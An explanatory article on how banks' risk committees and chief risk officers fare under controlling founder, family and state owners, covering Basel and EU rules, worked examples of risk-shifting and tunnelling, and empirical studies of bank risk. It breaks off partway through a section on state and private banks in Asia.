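# Bank risk governance under founder, family and state owners

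## Risk committees, chief risk officers and controlling owners

Shareholders supply only a small part of the money a bank lends, so failed loans can also hurt depositors and the governments that often insure deposits. Bank supervisors, the public authorities that license, inspect and can sanction banks, therefore expect a bank to monitor its own risk-taking as well as submit to inspection. The risk committee and the chief risk officer (CRO) do much of this monitoring. The committee, which is part of the board of directors, oversees how much risk the bank takes and how the bank measures it. The CRO is the executive who heads the staff that measure risk, and should be independent of the departments that earn money by taking it. The committee, the CRO and the CRO's staff together make up the bank's risk function.

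Risk committees and chief risk officers both answer to the board. Many banks have a controlling owner, a person, family, company or government with enough votes to decide who sits on that board. It is therefore uncertain whether a risk function can restrain the owner or only the owner's managers. The same uncertainty arises at several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because founders or private holders control them.

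### An ordinary year

Most large banks follow much the same annual routine for governing risk. The Basel Committee, an international body of central banks and supervisors that drafts common standards for banks, sets it out in full in *Corporate governance* (2026). The routine is based on the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount and types of risk it is willing to take to achieve its business plan. Senior managers may draft the written risk appetite statement, the risk committee advises on it, and the board adopts it. The statement combines figures, such as losses relative to earnings or capital, with descriptions of risks that are harder to measure, such as those involving reputation and money laundering.

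The CRO then turns the appetite into limits. Suppose a board will accept no more than €2 billion of loans to property developers. The CRO divides the sum among the bank's regional offices and sets a warning level at €1.8 billion. The risk committee receives regular reports on how much of each limit the bank has used, which limits it has breached and what managers are doing about the breaches. It reviews the bank's risk policies at least once a year and examines whether the pay scheme rewards people for taking risks that will only show up later. The board or the committee also receives the results of stress tests, which estimate the bank's losses in a recession or a market crash.

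If property loans reach €2.1 billion, the bank has breached its limit. Its rules should already provide for notifying the board, escalating the problem, and disciplining staff who took too much risk. The risk function may direct the lending office to cut the exposure. If the bank instead decides to carry the excess for a time, the risk function reports the exemption to the board and monitors the position.

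Every step of this routine applies to people below the board. The lending office must stay within the €2 billion limit, but the board set that limit and can change it next year.

### Seats on the committee and the CRO's job

The main international text is the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015), which replaced guidance from 2010 and gave much more space to risk governance. The 2026 edition keeps the principles as a chapter of the committee's consolidated guidelines. The principles are guidance, and each country's authorities decide how to apply them.

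The Basel Committee's principles require systemically important banks to have a risk committee and strongly recommend one for other banks, depending on their size and risk. Most of the committee's members should be independent directors, including the chair, who should not chair the full board or any other committee. Some members need experience in managing risk. The CRO should report directly to the board or the risk committee, be able to meet them without executive directors present, and have no responsibility for revenue-generating business.

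The board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment and dismissal, as the Bank for International Settlements also states in its summary, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*. If a bank removes its CRO, it should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The board or the committee also sets the CRO's pay and budget.

European Union law has more force, because member states must write it into their own statutes. Article 76(3) of the Capital Requirements Directive requires significant banks to set up a risk committee of board members who perform no executive function in the bank. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) amended Article 76 but left this paragraph unchanged. Member states had to adopt the changes by 10 January 2026 and apply them from the following day, though some parts of the directive take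 effect later.

The rest of the article is largely new wording. The text agreed between the Council of the EU and the Parliament requires the board to approve the bank's risk strategies and review them at least every two years. The non-executive side of the board (the directive's term is the management body "in its supervisory function") and the risk committee decide what information on risk they receive, in what form and how often. Risk managers must take an active part in drawing up the risk strategy and in all material risk decisions. They must also have direct access to the non-executive side of the board and be able to warn it when a risk develops. Nobody may remove the head of risk management, compliance or internal audit without the prior approval of the non-executive side.

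A related change, to Article 88, bars the chair of the supervisory side from serving as chief executive of the same bank at the same time. The ban does not depend on ownership, so it does not stop a founder who holds most of the shares from chairing the supervisory side after giving up the chief executive's post.

Both sets of rules thus require the board's consent, which helps protect the CRO from a chief executive who would prefer a more compliant risk officer. Where a controlling owner has chosen the directors, the strength of this protection depends on how independent they are of that owner.

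### Definitions of an independent director

The Basel Committee defines an independent director as a non-executive with no management responsibilities who is also free of any other undue influence, "internal or external, political or ownership", that would impede objective judgment. A founder's business partner or a minister's adviser could therefore fail the test. The definition does not list disqualifying ties or set a waiting period after a tie ends. The criterion is whether the influence impairs judgment, and the Committee leaves much of that assessment to the board and its nomination committee, which propose the candidates.

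The committee is also mild on directors selected by a controlling shareholder, the case that matters most here. It says directors have responsibilities to the bank as a whole, regardless of who appointed them. But where a controlling shareholder has selected directors, it says only that the board "may wish to" adopt specific procedures or hold periodic reviews. This leaves the decision to a board on which the owner's nominees may be in the majority.

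Article 91 of the directive requires every board member, including executives, to act with "independence of mind". This describes how a person reasons, and an owner's daughter may have it as well as anyone else. Article 76 excludes only executives from the risk committee, so the directive's text alone would allow a non-executive founder to sit on it. Article 91 is also relevant to owners when most of the board changes at once. If the outgoing members would otherwise assess their own replacements, a member state may allow the new members to be assessed after they take office.

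Joint suitability guidelines that the European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority issued in 2021 fill part of the gap. They distinguish independence of mind from "being independent" and list ties that normally rule out the latter. These ties include being the controlling shareholder, representing that shareholder's interests and working for it, and the guidelines apply this to state owners too. A bank can still try to persuade its supervisor that a director with such a tie is independent. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's rule for large bank holding companies requires only the risk committee's chair to be independent. The criteria are employment at the company, kinship with its executives and, beyond those, stock-exchange standards that do not treat a large shareholding as a bar in itself.

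The Basel principles and the European guidelines therefore cover ties to an owner, though both leave room for judgment. The directive's own condition for the risk committee and the specific tests in the American rule concern ties to management. This difference affects any evidence based on counts of independent directors. If a test covers only ties to management, a lawyer who has worked for the family for thirty years may count as independent, and a bank can report a fully independent risk committee even if no member is independent of the family.

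### Control rights and cash-flow rights

An owner's control rights are the share of votes the owner commands, and cash-flow rights are the owner's share of profits and losses. The two are equal when a person holds shares directly and every share carries one vote. They differ when the owner holds the bank through other companies, an arrangement economists call a pyramid.

Take a family that owns 51% of a holding company, which in turn owns 51% of a bank. The family decides how the holding company votes, so it commands 51% of the votes in the bank. But only 51% of the holding company's gains and losses belong to the family, and the holding company itself has only 51% of the bank's:

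cash-flow rights = 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26, or 26%

If a family owns 51% of a holding company that owns 51% of a bank, it controls 51% of the bank's votes, but its cash-flow rights, or share of the profits and losses, are only about 26%. The difference of 25 percentage points is the family's excess control rights. If the family also buys 5% of the bank directly, its votes rise to 56% and its cash-flow rights to about 31%. If it instead adds a second holding company to the chain, again at 51%, it keeps 51% of the votes while its cash-flow rights fall to about 13%.

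To measure ownership, Caprio, Laeven and Levine (2003), in *Governance and Bank Valuation*, listed every shareholder with more than 5% of a bank's votes. Where a shareholder was a company, they traced its own shareholders until they reached an ultimate owner. They counted a link in the chain as control if it carried at least 10% of the votes. They calculated cash-flow rights by multiplying the stakes along each chain and adding any stake the owner held directly.

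The 10% rule can overstate control. If a person owns 10% of a holding company that owns 51% of a bank, the rule would assign that person 51% of the bank's votes and about 5% of its cash-flow rights, even though the holding company's other shareholders might well outvote them.

### How common controlling owners are

Caprio and colleagues applied the method to 244 listed banks in 44 countries, taking up to ten of the largest in each and using mostly 2001 data. In the average country, three quarters of these banks had a controlling owner, meaning a shareholder with at least 10% of the votes, and the rest were widely held. Levine's slides on the same data, *Ownership & Governance of Banks*, break the figures down by type of owner.

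| Controlling owner | Share of all banks, average country | Share of banks with a controlling owner |
|---|---|---|
| None (widely held) | 25% | n/a |
| Family or individual | 39% | 52% |
| State | 14% | 19% |
| Widely held financial institution | 7% | 9% |
| Widely held non-financial company | 2% | 3% |
| Trust, foundation or other | 14% | 19% |

(Rounding takes the totals slightly above 100%.)

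Bank ownership varied widely between countries. Caprio and colleagues found no widely held banks in their sample in 21 of the 44 countries. In Canada, Ireland and the United States, more than 90% of the sampled banks were widely held, which may be one reason controlling owners can seem a special case to readers of the American literature. The state controlled none of the sampled banks in 29 countries, but more than half in Egypt, Greece, India, Indonesia and Thailand.

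A holder with 12% of the votes counts as a controlling owner in these figures but may not be able to choose the directors alone. The conclusions were the same with a 20% cut-off, and in 14 countries the controlling owner's average share of the votes was above 50%. According to Levine, 35% of banks had a large shareholder on the board, 14% had a descendant of the founder, and 3% had a founder.

The data are a quarter of a century old, and crises, rescues, mergers and privatisations have since changed the ownership of many banks. The sample also excludes unlisted banks, including those that a family or government owns outright, so the figures may understate how common such owners are among all banks. They are better evidence that controlling owners were the norm in most countries than of the exact proportion today.

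### Excessive risk and diversion

A controlling owner can harm a bank in two ways that call for different safeguards. The owner can push the bank into excessive risk, for instance through rapid growth in property lending on thin capital, because shareholders keep the gains while depositors and the public bear part of the losses. The owner can also take value out of the bank at the expense of depositors or other shareholders, which economists call diversion or tunnelling. Caprio and colleagues include theft, asset stripping, jobs for relatives and credit that enriches insiders while it hurts the bank. A wide gap between votes and cash-flow rights gives the owner more incentive to divert value, because the owner bears less of the loss.

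Risk appetite and limits are tools against excessive risk, but they may not restrain an owner, because a board that wants more risk can raise the limits. Diversion may not breach a limit. For example, a loan to the owner's hotel company at two percentage points below the market rate can fit within the bank's ceiling for hotels. Rules on related-party lending guard against diversion. They cover loans to the bank's owners, directors, their relatives or their companies. The Basel Committee expects the board to review and restrict such transactions, for example by requiring the terms an unrelated borrower would get, and expects directors with a conflict of interest to abstain from the vote. These rules work only if somebody in the bank knows who owns or controls the borrower. Excessive risk and diversion can also occur in the same loan, as when a bank lends a large part of its capital to its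 owner's failing business.

State ownership adds a complication because the government may also supervise the bank. The committee recommends full administrative separation between the officials who exercise ownership and those who supervise.

### Four powers

A risk function that exists on paper may still be unable to check an owner. The later sections test whether its staff have the power to get information, to refuse, to report outside the firm, and to keep their jobs after doing so. This four-part test was developed for this reference and does not come from any rulebook.

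The rules grant CROs and risk committees access to information more freely than any other power. The CRO must have access to all necessary information, and European risk committees can specify the reports they want. But an owner's other companies keep their own books, and a CRO with full access to the bank's files may still not learn who owns a borrower registered abroad.

The CRO's power to refuse is weaker. Some banks give the CRO a veto on the committee that approves large loans. The Basel Committee mentions this arrangement with some favour, since a CRO who has voted for a loan is badly placed to criticise it later. But when the bank decides to exceed a limit, the risk function's task is to report and monitor the excess. Under the European text, too, risk managers control how the bank carries out its risk strategy, while the board approves the strategy. A CRO can therefore refuse a lending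 manager, but has no comparable authority over a board that agrees with its owner.

Reporting outside the firm mainly means reporting to the supervisor. Under the Basel principles, banks should let employees report material concerns to it without fear of reprisal, and the bank is responsible for explaining a CRO's removal. The new paragraph of Article 76 on direct access covers warnings to the board's non-executive members, so these warnings stay inside the bank.

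Requiring board approval stops a chief executive from dismissing the CRO alone, and requiring disclosure makes a dismissal more awkward. But an owner with a loyal board can still obtain that approval, and the risk committee's members may owe their seats to that owner's votes.

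## What theory predicts when the owner appoints the overseers

Whether a controlling owner has reason to overrule a risk committee depends on who would bear the losses. Two examples with invented numbers illustrate the incentives for excessive risk and for diversion.

### A gamble with insured deposits

A hypothetical bank has assets of 100, funded by 92 of deposits and 8 of the owner's equity. A public insurer guarantees the deposits, and the example ignores interest. The bank can hold one of two loan books. The safe book will be worth 102 at the end of the year. The risky book will be worth 116 or 80, with equal odds.

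| | Assets at year end | Depositors receive | Owner receives | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe book | 102 | 92 | 10 | 0 |
| Risky book, good outcome | 116 | 92 | 24 | 0 |
| Risky book, bad outcome | 80 | 92 | 0 | 12 |
| Risky book, average | 98 | 92 | 12 | 6 |

The risky book is worth less in total, 98 on average against 102, but the owner expects to get 12 from it instead of 10 because limited liability caps the owner's loss at the 8 already invested. The insurer expects to lose 6, which covers the owner's extra 2 and the 4 in lost value. Depositors get their 92 either way, so they have no reason to withdraw their money or ask questions.

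Laeven and Levine (2008) argue in *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking* that owners with only a small part of their wealth in a bank gain from raising its risk once it has collected deposits, and that deposit insurance strengthens this incentive. Salaried managers tend to want less risk because, if the bank failed, they would lose their jobs and any skills specific to that bank would become worthless. The owner of such a bank may therefore want to take risks that the chief executive resists.

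More equity weakens the owner's incentive to choose the riskier book. If the bank had 12 of equity and 88 of deposits, both books would be worth 14 to the owner, and with any more equity the safe book would be the better choice. This is one argument for minimum capital requirements. But Laeven and Levine point out that owners may respond to a stricter requirement by choosing riskier assets to make up for the cost of the extra capital.

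### A loan that will not be repaid

Now suppose the bank holds the safe book but lends 5 to a company that belongs entirely to the bank's controlling owner, and the company will never repay. The owner has a majority of the votes but only 20% of the cash-flow rights. The owner gains 5 through the company and bears 1 of the bank's loss of 5, so the owner ends up 4 better off and the other shareholders 4 worse off. An owner with 80% of the cash-flow rights would bear 4 of the loss, for a net gain of only 1.

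owner's net gain = loan × (1 − cash-flow rights)

By this formula, any owner with less than 100% would take the loan. But diversion usually has costs, such as lawyers, intermediaries and the risk of prosecution. If these costs use up 2 of the 5, the owner with 20% still gains 2, while the owner with 80% loses 1 and so has reason not to take the loan.

In a bank, even full ownership may not deter diversion. Suppose a bank with equity of 8 lends 12 to a company owned by its sole shareholder, and the company does not repay. The owner gains 12 through the company but can lose no more than the 8 of equity in the bank, so the owner comes out 4 ahead and the deposit insurer pays that 4. Limits on related-party lending therefore matter even at a bank with no outside shareholders to protect.

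### What a risk committee changes

One framework in financial economics predicts when a board that works purely for its shareholders would want a risk committee. At a simple lender, the accounts already show most of what directors need, such as loan losses and leverage, and an audit committee checks them. A bank that trades derivatives depends instead on forward-looking estimates such as value at risk, the loss that the bank should exceed only rarely, for instance on one day in a hundred. Accounting standards do not specify how to calculate these figures, so directors with the right expertise have to check that the figures are sound, that they cover the whole bank and that managers keep to risk limits.

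A committee also has drawbacks. It takes up directors' limited time, and directors who are not on it may stop paying attention to risk. The framework therefore predicts that large, complex banks with little equity will benefit most from a committee.

In this framework, a committee's job is to keep risk at the level the board wants. This doesn't imply lower risk, and directors who trust their figures may be willing to accept more. Risk is excessive when shareholders are not adequately paid for taking it, so the insurer's expected loss of 6 does not enter the calculation.

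At a controlled bank, a competent committee may not reduce risk. In the first example, it would report that the risky book could fall to 80, but an owner who cares only about the average result would still choose that book. The committee might even increase the bank's risk if its reports revealed that the chief executive had been holding the safe book without the owner's knowledge.

The same committee can still protect the owner from staff. A third loan book that ends at 108 or 84, with equal odds, is worth only 8 to the owner, but it may appeal to a trader who earns a bonus in good years and repays nothing in bad ones. The committee's limits will stop that trader, as the owner wants.

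In the second example, the committee could establish that the owner's company cannot repay, but the owner already knew that. The finding matters only if it reaches somebody who would bear the loss, or if a director is willing to refuse the loan. If a branch manager had proposed to lend 5 to his own brother, the owner would have borne a fifth of the loss for no benefit and would have welcomed the refusal.

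A committee might still restrain the owner indirectly. A supervisor can read its minutes, which makes it harder for the bank to claim later that nobody foresaw a loss. Its members may also refuse, out of professional conscience, to approve what the owner wants.

### Directors whom the owner elects

There is a long-running dispute in company law about how far directors' consciences can be relied on. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017) argue in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* that formal independence does little to prepare directors for a conflict with the owner. To judge such a conflict well, directors need some incentive to protect the other shareholders and no incentive to favour the owner, and ordinary election rules meet neither condition.

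At a company without a controlling owner, the shareholders who would bear the losses from a chief executive's excesses also elect the directors meant to prevent them. At a controlled company, the same voting rule makes the directors answerable to the owner. The owner rarely has to dismiss anyone, since a director who is not renominated leaves when the term ends. The owner does not need to make threats either, because directors can foresee the consequences of a refusal. A well-advised owner would cite some other reason for replacing a director who refused. Many directors will also feel some gratitude to the owner for appointing them.

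Owners can also reward directors with other appointments. Lin (2019), in *Beyond Beholden*, studied directors who negotiated with a controlling shareholder on behalf of the other shareholders in buyouts between 2000 and 2014. Of the 77 controlling shareholders in her data, 28 had given at least one of these directors a board seat or an executive post at another company they controlled. Among individuals who controlled several listed companies, 87% had such repeat relationships. The figures do not show that any director accepted a lower price to earn a post, and an owner might simply reappoint people who had proved capable.

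Lin expects an owner's influence to grow with the number of companies the owner controls and the degree to which one person makes the decisions. By that reasoning, the head of a family business group can offer a director more than a founder whose only company is the bank can. A government has many posts to fill, but several ministries may have to agree on who gets them.

Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that the law should not rely heavily on directors whose incentives work against good oversight. They accept that professionalism and legal duty affect directors' behaviour, as well as the desire for re-election. They also cite studies from Korea, India and elsewhere which suggest that independent directors can raise share values at controlled firms.

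Defenders of ordinary independent directors put more trust in reputation, because a director known for giving in to an owner may find it hard to win a seat at other companies. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025), in *How to Control Controller Conflicts*, reply that investors follow large, visible deals most closely, so reputation should restrain directors least in smaller transactions. A loan to the owner will often be a smaller transaction. The owner's opinion also matters more than the market's to a director who hopes to stay on the board.

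Fisch and Solomon (2024) take the other side of the legal debate in *Control and Its Discontents*, arguing that the courts of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, had become too suspicious of controlling shareholders. They consider strict review hard to justify except in buyouts of the remaining shareholders and similar deals. They also argue that the courts' approach conflicts with the economic reasons for limiting controllers' duties, particularly when controllers act as shareholders.

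Delaware's legislature moved in the same direction in March 2025. It allowed approval by independent directors to shield an owner's conflicted transactions from close judicial review, except in such buyouts. Bebchuk and Kastiel call the distinction incoherent, because a director who cannot be trusted to resist the owner over a buyout has no stronger incentive to resist over a loan. Their logic seems right, but it doesn't show how often directors actually give way.

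### Directors who answer to other shareholders

As a remedy, Bebchuk and Hamdani propose "enhanced-independence" directors, who depend on the votes of shareholders other than the owner. At a minimum, these shareholders could veto the appointment, re-election or removal of such a director. If the owner held 60% of the votes, a candidate would need both an overall majority and a majority of the votes cast by holders of the remaining 40%.

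Giving the other shareholders a veto over the owner's nominees is probably not enough, because the owner knows more about the candidates and is better placed to nominate them. Under a stronger proposal, both sides must approve a director's first appointment, but the other shareholders alone decide on re-election. The owner could then keep out an unsuitable candidate, but could not punish a sitting director for refusing a loan. The board would have at least two of these directors, always fewer than half its members, and they would have a decisive say only where the owner has a conflict of interest.

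Several countries have tried giving minority shareholders a say in choosing directors. Italian law reserves at least one seat for a candidate from a minority list. Israeli law requires two external directors. The other shareholders can veto their first appointment and later re-elect them against the owner's wishes. Britain's listing rules of 2014 required both the shareholders as a whole and the minority separately to vote on independent directors. If the two votes conflicted, an ordinary majority of all shareholders could settle the matter about three months later, so an owner with most of the votes could wait out the minority's objection.

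Critics say that such directors would interfere with the owner's strategy and divide the board. Bebchuk and Hamdani answer that directors with a minority of the seats and a limited remit cannot run the company, and that some friction is useful when interests conflict. A stronger objection is that small shareholders may not bother to vote. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite research which found that Israeli institutional investors did not vote on directors even where they had a veto, but Bebchuk and Hamdani expect the mere possibility of a revolt to deter the worst abuses.

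Tesla's shareholders also showed little opposition to the directors whose decision on Elon Musk's pay later came before a court. Bebchuk and Kastiel respond that these investors had no reason to think their votes on directors would affect how courts treated such decisions, and that they would vote more carefully if they had one. That is plausible but largely untested. Strampelli's *How to Enhance Directors' Independence at Controlled Companies* would also give independent directors full access to information about the owner's transactions and disclose more of their views on those transactions. These additions would strengthen the directors' powers to obtain information and to report outside the firm.

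For banks, this remedy has a more serious weakness than voter apathy. Directors elected by outside shareholders would answer to those shareholders, who lose from diversion but can gain from risk. If outside shareholders hold 80% of the cash-flow rights in the two examples, the owner's unpaid loan costs them 4, so their directors should refuse it. But the risky book is worth 9.6 to them and the safe one 8, so the same directors should vote for the risky book. In any case, the proposal would leave business strategy, which largely determines a bank's appetite for risk, to the owner's side of the board. Better-chosen directors could therefore curb diversion without protecting the deposit insurer. Where the owner or the state holds all the shares, there are no minority shareholders to elect them.

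### The case for a cautious owner

The owner in the examples so far has cared only about the average result and could walk away from a failed bank without further loss. Many families can't, because their fortune may be largely invested in the bank, they may expect to pass it on to their children, and their other businesses may trade under the same name. Laeven and Levine acknowledge that theory predicts less appetite for risk among owners with much of their wealth in the bank. A controlling family may well be more careful than shareholders who hold small stakes in many companies and lose little if one fails.

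Adjusting the first example shows this. Economists model a dislike of risk by assuming that each extra unit of wealth matters less than the one before, for instance by scoring an outcome as the square root of the owner's total wealth. For an owner with no wealth outside the bank, the safe book scores √10, or 3.16. The risky book gives an even chance of √24 or nothing, for an average of 2.45, so this owner chooses the safe book. If the owner has another 100 invested elsewhere, the safe book scores 10.49 and the risky one 10.57, so the owner chooses the risky book. The two books score the same when the owner's outside wealth is 8, equal to the stake in the bank, so on this measure an owner with more than half of the family fortune in the bank chooses the safe book.

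A valuable licence has a similar effect even on an owner who does not mind risk. Suppose the licence is worth V in future profits if the bank survives the year, and nothing if it fails.

safe book = 10 + V

risky book = 12 + V/2

The safe book is better for the owner whenever V exceeds 4, which is half the bank's equity. Damage to a family's name has the same effect, since the family's other businesses would also lose customers and credit if the bank failed.

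If most controlling owners are cautious, much of the worry about risk committees is misplaced. A cautious owner wants what the deposit insurer wants, and a CRO who tells a reckless lending manager to stop will have the support of the most powerful person in the bank. Dispersed shareholders each have little at stake, so they may give the CRO weaker support.

However, this caution can weaken. Suppose losses reduce the bank's assets from 100 to 94, leaving equity of 2, and the two books can still gain or lose the same amounts as before. The safe book is now worth 4 to the owner and the risky one 9. The licence must be worth more than 10, instead of 4, to keep the owner cautious, and a failing bank's licence is likely to be losing value. A pyramid also weakens caution, because it lets a family control a bank with a small part of its fortune. New capital from other investors will not restore the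 owner's caution.

An owner who is cautious about the bank's survival may still divert its money. A family determined to protect its name, for example, may be especially tempted to use the bank to rescue another of its companies.

State owners fit this argument less well. A government that owns the bank and also bears the insurer's losses should choose the safe book, which is worth 10 to it, over the risky one, which is worth only 6 (12 minus 6). But the officials who exercise the state's votes have almost no personal cash-flow rights. A minister who arranges a loan of 5 for a political ally bears practically none of the loss, and so has a strong incentive to divert the bank's funds even though the state as a whole may have reason for caution.

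### What the data should show

These arguments lead to different predictions, which statistics, loan records and case histories can test.

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners gain from gambling with insured deposits | More risk where a diversified owner is powerful, especially with deposit insurance and thin equity | Powerful, diversified owners take no more risk than managers of widely held banks |
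| Concentrated owners are cautious | Less risk where the bank is most of the owner's fortune or its licence is valuable, with the effect fading as equity runs out | Such owners take as much risk as diversified ones |
| Excess control rights encourage diversion | More and cheaper lending to the owner's companies as the gap between votes and cash-flow rights widens | Loans to owners look like loans to strangers, whatever the gap |
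| A risk committee serves the board that appoints it | Fewer breaches by staff, but no general fall in risk, and at controlled banks risk that follows the owner's wishes | Committees reduce risk even where the owner wants more |
| Directors whom the owner elects are weak monitors | Formal independence does little to stop diversion, while directors who answer to other shareholders do more | Ordinary independent directors block the owner's loans just as often |

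Researchers can observe an owner's stake in a bank but seldom the rest of the owner's fortune. Laeven and Levine could not obtain data on this other wealth, so they used indirect signs, such as whether a family owned the bank.

A strong risk committee at a low-risk bank is also ambiguous evidence, because the committee may have restrained the owner, or a cautious owner may have wanted both the committee and the low risk. The most informative cases are those in which the owner wanted a loan or a gamble that the risk function opposed.

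## What statistical comparisons of banks show

Banks seldom disclose in their annual reports that an owner wanted a loan the CRO opposed, so researchers who compare many banks rely on indirect evidence. They ask whether banks with powerful owners are riskier than others, and whether banks with a strong risk function are safer. Their answers depend partly on how they measure risk.

### The Z-score and non-performing loans

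The Z-score estimates how far a bank's profits would have to fall to wipe out its equity. It uses three figures from the accounts:

Z = (return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets

Suppose a bank earns 1% on its assets in an average year and has equity of 8% of assets. If the standard deviation of its return is 0.5 percentage points, its Z-score is (1 + 8) ÷ 0.5, or 18. The return would have to fall 18 standard deviations below its average to wipe out the equity. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, the score would be 6. A higher score means a safer bank. Researchers usually take the logarithm of the score, because a few very stable banks would otherwise dominate the results.

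A bank can raise its Z-score by adding equity without changing its loans. The score also gives little information about the risk of rare, very large losses if none occurred in the years used to calculate it.

Non-performing loans are loans on which the borrower has stopped paying as agreed, usually for at least 90 days. Researchers measure them as a share of total loans. This ratio is slow to reflect risky lending, since a property loan made in a boom may not fail for years. Rapid growth also lowers it temporarily. If a bank with a ratio of 5% doubles its total loans, the ratio drops to 2.5% until some of the new loans go bad. A related measure is loan loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for losses it expects on its loans.

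All these figures depend on how honestly the bank reports on its borrowers. Some researchers therefore add measures based on share prices, such as the volatility of a bank's stock. These reflect what investors believe about the bank and exist only for listed banks.

### Owners with large stakes

Laeven and Levine calculated Z-scores for 288 large listed banks in 48 countries over 1996–2001 and compared them with each bank's ownership in 2001. Banks whose controlling owner had larger cash-flow rights were riskier.

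The simplest estimate implies that if a widely held bank had a Z-score of about 16, which was typical of the sample, a similar bank whose owner had half the cash-flow rights would score just under 8. Part of this gap reflects differences between countries. When Laeven and Levine compared banks only with others in the same country, the estimate fell by about half, which would put the second bank at about 11. The statistical support was also weaker, but the direction of the effect stayed the same. It also held when they instead measured risk by the volatility of share prices or earnings, and when they left out each country in turn.

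This agrees with the prediction that owners gain from gambling with insured deposits. Laeven and Levine found no support for the rival prediction that owners become cautious when most of their fortune is in the bank. The pattern did not change at very large stakes, or where a founder or a founder's descendant sat on one of the bank's boards. But these are rough, indirect tests of caution, and founders were still active at only about 3% of the banks, so the data provide very little evidence about founders in particular.

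The link between large owners and risk was weaker in countries whose laws protect small shareholders well, and it was not statistically significant where protection was strongest.

### The same rule under different owners

Laeven and Levine's most important finding for regulation is that the same rule can be associated with less risk at one bank and more at another, depending on who owns each bank. The table shows the estimated change in risk, measured in standard deviations of the Z-score, when each rule is one standard deviation stricter or, for deposit insurance, more common.

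| Rule | Widely held bank | Bank whose owner has 50% of cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|
| Capital requirements | 0.3 less risk | 0.2 more risk |
| Limits on business other than lending | No significant change | 0.4 more risk |
| Deposit insurance | No significant change | 0.4 more risk |

Since the model is linear, the estimated effect of capital requirements changes sign when the owner has about 30% of the cash-flow rights. This fits Laeven and Levine's argument that owners may turn to riskier assets to make up for the burden of a strict rule. The bank can also meet a capital requirement with other investors' money, so the rule may not put more of the owner's wealth at stake.

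Although Laeven and Levine did not study risk committees, their result is a good reason not to assume that a governance rule will work or fail at controlled banks just because it does at widely held ones.

### Excess control rights

Laeven and Levine found no significant relation between a bank's risk and the gap between an owner's voting and cash-flow rights. But Saghi-Zedek and Tarazi (2015) studied 788 European banks over 2002–2010 and found that, outside the worst years of the financial crisis, voting rights in excess of cash-flow rights were associated with lower profits and higher risk. These associations were stronger in family-controlled banks.

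The two findings may be less contradictory than they look. The gap gives an owner a reason to divert money, but diversion can leave the Z-score almost unchanged. If the bank with a return of 1%, equity of 8% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points loses 0.2% of assets every year on cheap loans to the owner's companies, its return falls to 0.8%. The owner has then taken a fifth of its profits, but its Z-score has fallen only from 18 to 17.6. Lower profits are a more natural sign of diversion, and the European study found them.

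Saghi-Zedek and Tarazi's result on family banks fits the theory that a family with other businesses has more places to send the bank's money. The result doesn't show where the money went, because financial accounts combine thousands of loans into a few totals. Studies of individual loans can identify the borrower.

### Risk functions at American banks

Research on risk functions began mostly with American banks, few of which have a controlling owner. These banks show what a risk function can do to restrain managers, which provides a baseline for the harder case of restraining a controlling owner.

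Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength of the risk function at large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. A bank scored higher if it had a CRO who ranked among its senior and best-paid executives, and a risk committee that was experienced and met often. Banks with high scores held fewer of the mortgage securities that caused heavy losses in the financial crisis, and had fewer bad loans and smaller losses on the worst days in the stock market. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks whose CRO reported directly to the board, rather than to the chief executive, earned better returns in the crisis.

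The index measures the CRO's standing, not just whether somebody holds the title. This may explain why its results are more favourable than those for risk committees alone. After adjustment for size and other differences, large American banks that had a risk committee in 2006 had no lower volatility and no fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008 than those without one.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created something close to an experiment by requiring listed bank holding companies with more than $10 billion of assets to have a board risk committee. Some already had one, and others had to create one. Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen (2024) compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should otherwise be similar. They also compared the change in risk at banks that had to create a committee with the change at banks that already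 had one. Neither comparison showed that the mandate reduced risk.

Banks that had set up a committee by choice look somewhat better. Those that also staffed it with people experienced in risk or finance had fewer bad loans afterwards and earned more for each unit of risk. A bank that chooses a committee and fills it with experts probably cares about risk already, so the committee may explain only part of the difference. The mandate had no detectable effect, which also fits the theory that a committee keeps risk at whatever level the board wants.

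In these results, at banks where the risk function has only managers to restrain, having a senior, well-paid chief risk officer is associated with lower risk, but a legal duty to form a committee had no measurable effect.

### State and private banks in Asia

The direct comparison of risk functions under different owners is *Risk governance and bank risk-taking behavior* (Abid, Gull and colleagues, 2021). It covers 185 listed commercial banks in 12 Asian countries, from Turkey to Japan, over 2010–2017. The state owned 68 of the banks and private shareholders owned the other 117.

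The state banks more often had a CRO (92% of yearly observations, against 85% at private banks) and a risk committee (90% against 83%). Their committees were also larger and met more often. But their CROs counted as independent in only 58% of observations, against 67% at private banks, and their chief executive chaired the board in 34%, against only 5% at private banks.

The study classes every bank not owned by the state as "private", grouping together any founder-controlled, family-controlled and widely held banks in the sample. The five largest shareholders together held 55% of the average private bank, so many of these banks probably had a powerful owner. The study can compare the state with all other owners, but it cannot show how a risk function performs under family owners.

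Abid and colleagues measured credit risk by loan loss provisions as a share of loans, liquidity risk by loans as a share of deposits, insolvency risk by the Z-score, and operational risk by the standard deviation of the return on assets. They concluded that risk functions reduce risk at private banks but reduce it much less at state banks, which have them mainly to look respectable.

Their detailed results support a narrower claim. The table lists the kinds of risk that were significantly lower where a bank had each feature.

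| Feature of the risk function | State banks | Private banks |
|---|---|---|
| Has a risk committee | Liquidity | Liquidity, operational |
| Larger committee | Credit | Credit, liquidity, insolvency, operational |
| More committee meetings | Credit (weak evidence) | Credit, liquidity |
| Has a CRO | Credit | Liquidity, operational |
| Independent CRO | Credit | Credit, liquidity, operational |

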